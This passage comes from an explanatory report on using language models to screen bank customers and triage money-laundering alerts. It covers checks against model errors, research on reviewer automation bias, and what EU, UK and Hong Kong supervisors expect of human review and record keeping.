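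Cleared alerts need checking more than escalated ones, because a person already reviews escalated alerts and can correct the model's mistakes. Nobody looks at a cleared alert unless the bank samples it. Matches that the system declares by itself also need checking, since a false match can leave an innocent customer without an account. Sampling cleared alerts can't reveal listed people who never raised an alert, so the bank also has to run prepared test names through the search.

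### Safeguards against particular errors

Each safeguard below stops only some errors, so a bank should know which of its test results each one is expected to improve.

The most reliable method is to have ordinary software compare birth dates by a fixed rule. This would have prevented most of DeepSeek's misses in Huyut's experiment, but it doesn't help when a date is missing.

The second check uses software to block any clearance that contradicts the model's stated reasons. Such contradictions caused most of Qwen's misses but were rare overall, since the three models' decisions matched their assessments in 98.6% to 100% of all alerts. The check can't catch a wrong decision that follows logically from a wrong reason.

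For written reports, the bank can require an exact source passage for every claim about a person, and software can confirm that the passage appears on the cited page. This catches invented facts and helps a reviewer spot an arrest reported as a conviction, but the five-sentence report on Velichkin would have passed this check. The bank should therefore also require the model to state what connects each source to the customer, such as a birth date or an employer. That entry would be blank for the newspaper and the court notice, so a person would review both sources.

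The last safeguard is to allow the model to use only the records it is given, not its memory. An instruction may not be enough, so the bank should test whether the model follows it. One test is to delete the only source for a claim and run the case again. If the claim still appears, it came from somewhere else. Another test, for a customer who shares a name with someone famous, is to replace that name with an invented one throughout the customer's record and the articles, which shouldn't change the conclusion.

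### A test of evidence-based triage

*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) tested several of these ideas together. Its system sorted alerts about suspicious payments, rather than names, into those to dismiss, monitor or escalate. The paper mainly used a public set of 20,000 artificial alerts modelled on a real bank's data.

For each alert, the system collects a small set of evidence, such as transactions, customer details and bank policies, and gives every item an identifier. The model must cite these identifiers in its reasons and list contradicting or missing evidence separately. Software then rejects citations of items that don't exist and figures that don't match the evidence, and runs the model again. Finally, the system removes an important item or changes a fact, reruns the model, and checks whether the decision and the reasons change accordingly.

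| | Model alone | With evidence bundle | With evidence and what-if checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations of items that exist | 62% | 96% | 98% |
| Sentences whose cited items contain the names and figures stated | 54% | 83% | 88% |
| Appropriate change after removal of key evidence | 39% | 57% | 76% |
| Wrong amounts, dates or totals | 11% | 6% | 3% |
| Invented policies | 14% | 5% | 2% |
| Escalated alerts that were suspicious (precision) | 31% | 49% | 53% |
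| Suspicious alerts escalated (recall) | 60% | 73% | 75% |

Most of the improvement came from supplying evidence. The what-if checks helped most with the third row, which measures whether the model used the evidence it cited. Even the full system failed that test about a quarter of the time. If 12% of sentences lack support in the items they cite, an eight-sentence note will contain about one unsupported sentence.

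The near-perfect citations are less impressive than they look, because the software was designed to reject false ones. To count as support, a cited item only has to contain the same names and figures, so an article about a convicted namesake would pass.

The full system missed a quarter of the suspicious alerts, which would be unacceptable for sanctions screening. A simple threshold rule missed slightly fewer (22%), but only 18% of the alerts it escalated were suspicious. Torres and colleagues acknowledge that artificial data may not reflect a bank's real work and that experts should review the explanations. Their results are good evidence for requiring citations and for testing systems by removing evidence, but not for letting such a system clear names.

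### Do reviewers catch the model's mistakes?

People sometimes accept automated advice when they would have done better without it, which psychologists call automation bias. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 40 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. The suggestions were deliberately wrong for 12 of the mammograms. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Good advice may explain part of the gap, but experience didn't fully protect radiologists from bad advice.

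Other experiments found a much weaker effect. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials of an identification task, and West Point cadets did so in 3.9%. Both groups made the opposite error, rejecting correct advice, more often. That error can also do harm in screening, because a reviewer who rejects a correct warning clears a listed person.

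One difference is that these participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which reviews earlier research, asking people to decide first reduces over-reliance. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the advice is easy compared with doing the task alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people in which participants corrected fewer of the AI's errors when a correction took extra work.

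Professionals doing their own jobs may be more careful than volunteers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Those four all tested experts on realistic tasks, and the studies that did find bias under those conditions found much less of it. Many of the others used online workers with little reason to check anything.

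Bank reviewers are experts doing real work, which is reassuring, but they will see far fewer mistakes than the radiologists, who got wrong advice on 30% of their cases. Suppose one alert in 1,000 is a true match and the model recommends clearing 2% of the true matches. A reviewer who read every recommendation would see one such mistake in 50,000 alerts. At 12 minutes per alert, that is one mistake in 10,000 hours, or five to six years of full-time work, and the reviewer is very unlikely to keep looking for mistakes that long.

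Research on financial crime offers little direct evidence, because studies have tended to measure whether staff like a model's explanations. In *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026), a team of three analysts said that model-written summaries reduced the effort of sorting alerts about suspected money mules (people who move criminals' money through their accounts). The analysts may have checked the evidence faster, or they may have checked less of it.

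A bank can test how wrong recommendations affect its reviewers by adding prepared alerts that contain them to the ordinary queue. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes a way to measure how often wrong advice overturns a correct first judgment. For example, suppose reviewers judge 40 prepared alerts correctly from the records, then see a wrong recommendation on each and change their minds about 10. The wrong recommendations have overturned a quarter of their correct judgments. Showing reviewers the records before the model's opinion is also a sensible way to handle real alerts, but it saves less time, so a bank might use it only for the alerts where a miss would do most harm.

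### What the law and supervisors expect

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024) makes human involvement a legal requirement for banks from 10 July 2027. Article 76(5) allows decisions that result from automated processes or AI systems on three conditions:

- The systems process only data that the firm obtained under the regulation's customer due-diligence rules.
- A decision to accept, refuse or keep a customer, to carry out or refuse an occasional transaction, or to change the extent of the checks is subject to "meaningful human intervention" to ensure that it is accurate and appropriate.
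- The customer can get an explanation and challenge the decision, except in relation to a report of suspicious activity.

The first condition seems to favour excluding from the evidence anything a model recalls from training, because that hardly seems to be data the bank obtained about its customer. Another paragraph of the article requires procedures that distinguish allegations, investigations, proceedings and convictions. A model that reports an arrest as a conviction fails to make that distinction, so the test set should include people who were acquitted.

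Article 76(5) doesn't define "meaningful". Meelo, a compliance vendor, summarises European guidance on automated decisions as requiring someone with the authority and competence to change the outcome. Formal authority is weak evidence of meaningful review if the person always agrees. If reviewers have approved 10,000 recommendations in a row, either the model was right every time or the reviewers weren't checking. The simplest way to tell which is to include recommendations with deliberate errors and see whether reviewers catch them.

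It is also unclear how the condition applies to cleared alerts. The condition covers decisions to accept a customer, and clearing a customer's only alert may make acceptance possible. Huyut points out that a model saves work by clearing alerts without human involvement, and recommends drawing the sample for human review from those alerts. The regulation leaves open whether reviewing a sample would be enough or a person must look at each case.

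Financial supervisors have said more about testing than about language models. The FCA considers it good practice to test alert investigations periodically and to run new tests after important changes to lists or systems. It criticises firms that rely on a vendor's old settings. Some firms had to ask their vendor why certain names had produced no alert. AML Analytics reports that Gibraltar's gambling regulator got "materially different results" from the same technology when it was configured differently. A vendor's own test results may therefore not apply to a particular bank.

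Hong Kong's banking supervisor, the HKMA, is more specific about AI. Its *Regulatory feedback and updates* (2026), a set of training slides without legal force, calls for quality checks and for explainable, transparent logic when banks use AI for sanctions screening. It also recommends independent, expert testers and more frequent tests where the risk is higher. The HKMA isn't trying to discourage the technology, and an HKMA circular (2026) announced a June workshop on uses of AI agents against financial crime.

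The European Banking Authority (2025) reports that more than half of the entries in the EU database of serious compliance failures suggest that improper use of compliance software was at least partly to blame. It cites a lack of expertise, poor governance and weak oversight. According to the law firm Maples, 277 material weaknesses involved tools for accepting, monitoring or screening customers. These figures cover compliance software of every kind and count only failures, so they don't show how often a tool fails, but they do suggest that using a good model properly is harder than buying one.

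Supervisors may also want to reconstruct a decision years later. Under Article 77 of the European Union's regulation, a bank must normally keep its due-diligence documents for five years after the relationship ends or the bank refuses the customer. It may store references instead of copies only if it can produce the information immediately and nobody can alter it. A link to a news article doesn't meet that standard, because the publisher can change or delete the page. The bank should save the text of the relevant passage, along with the prompt, the model's version and the model's answer.
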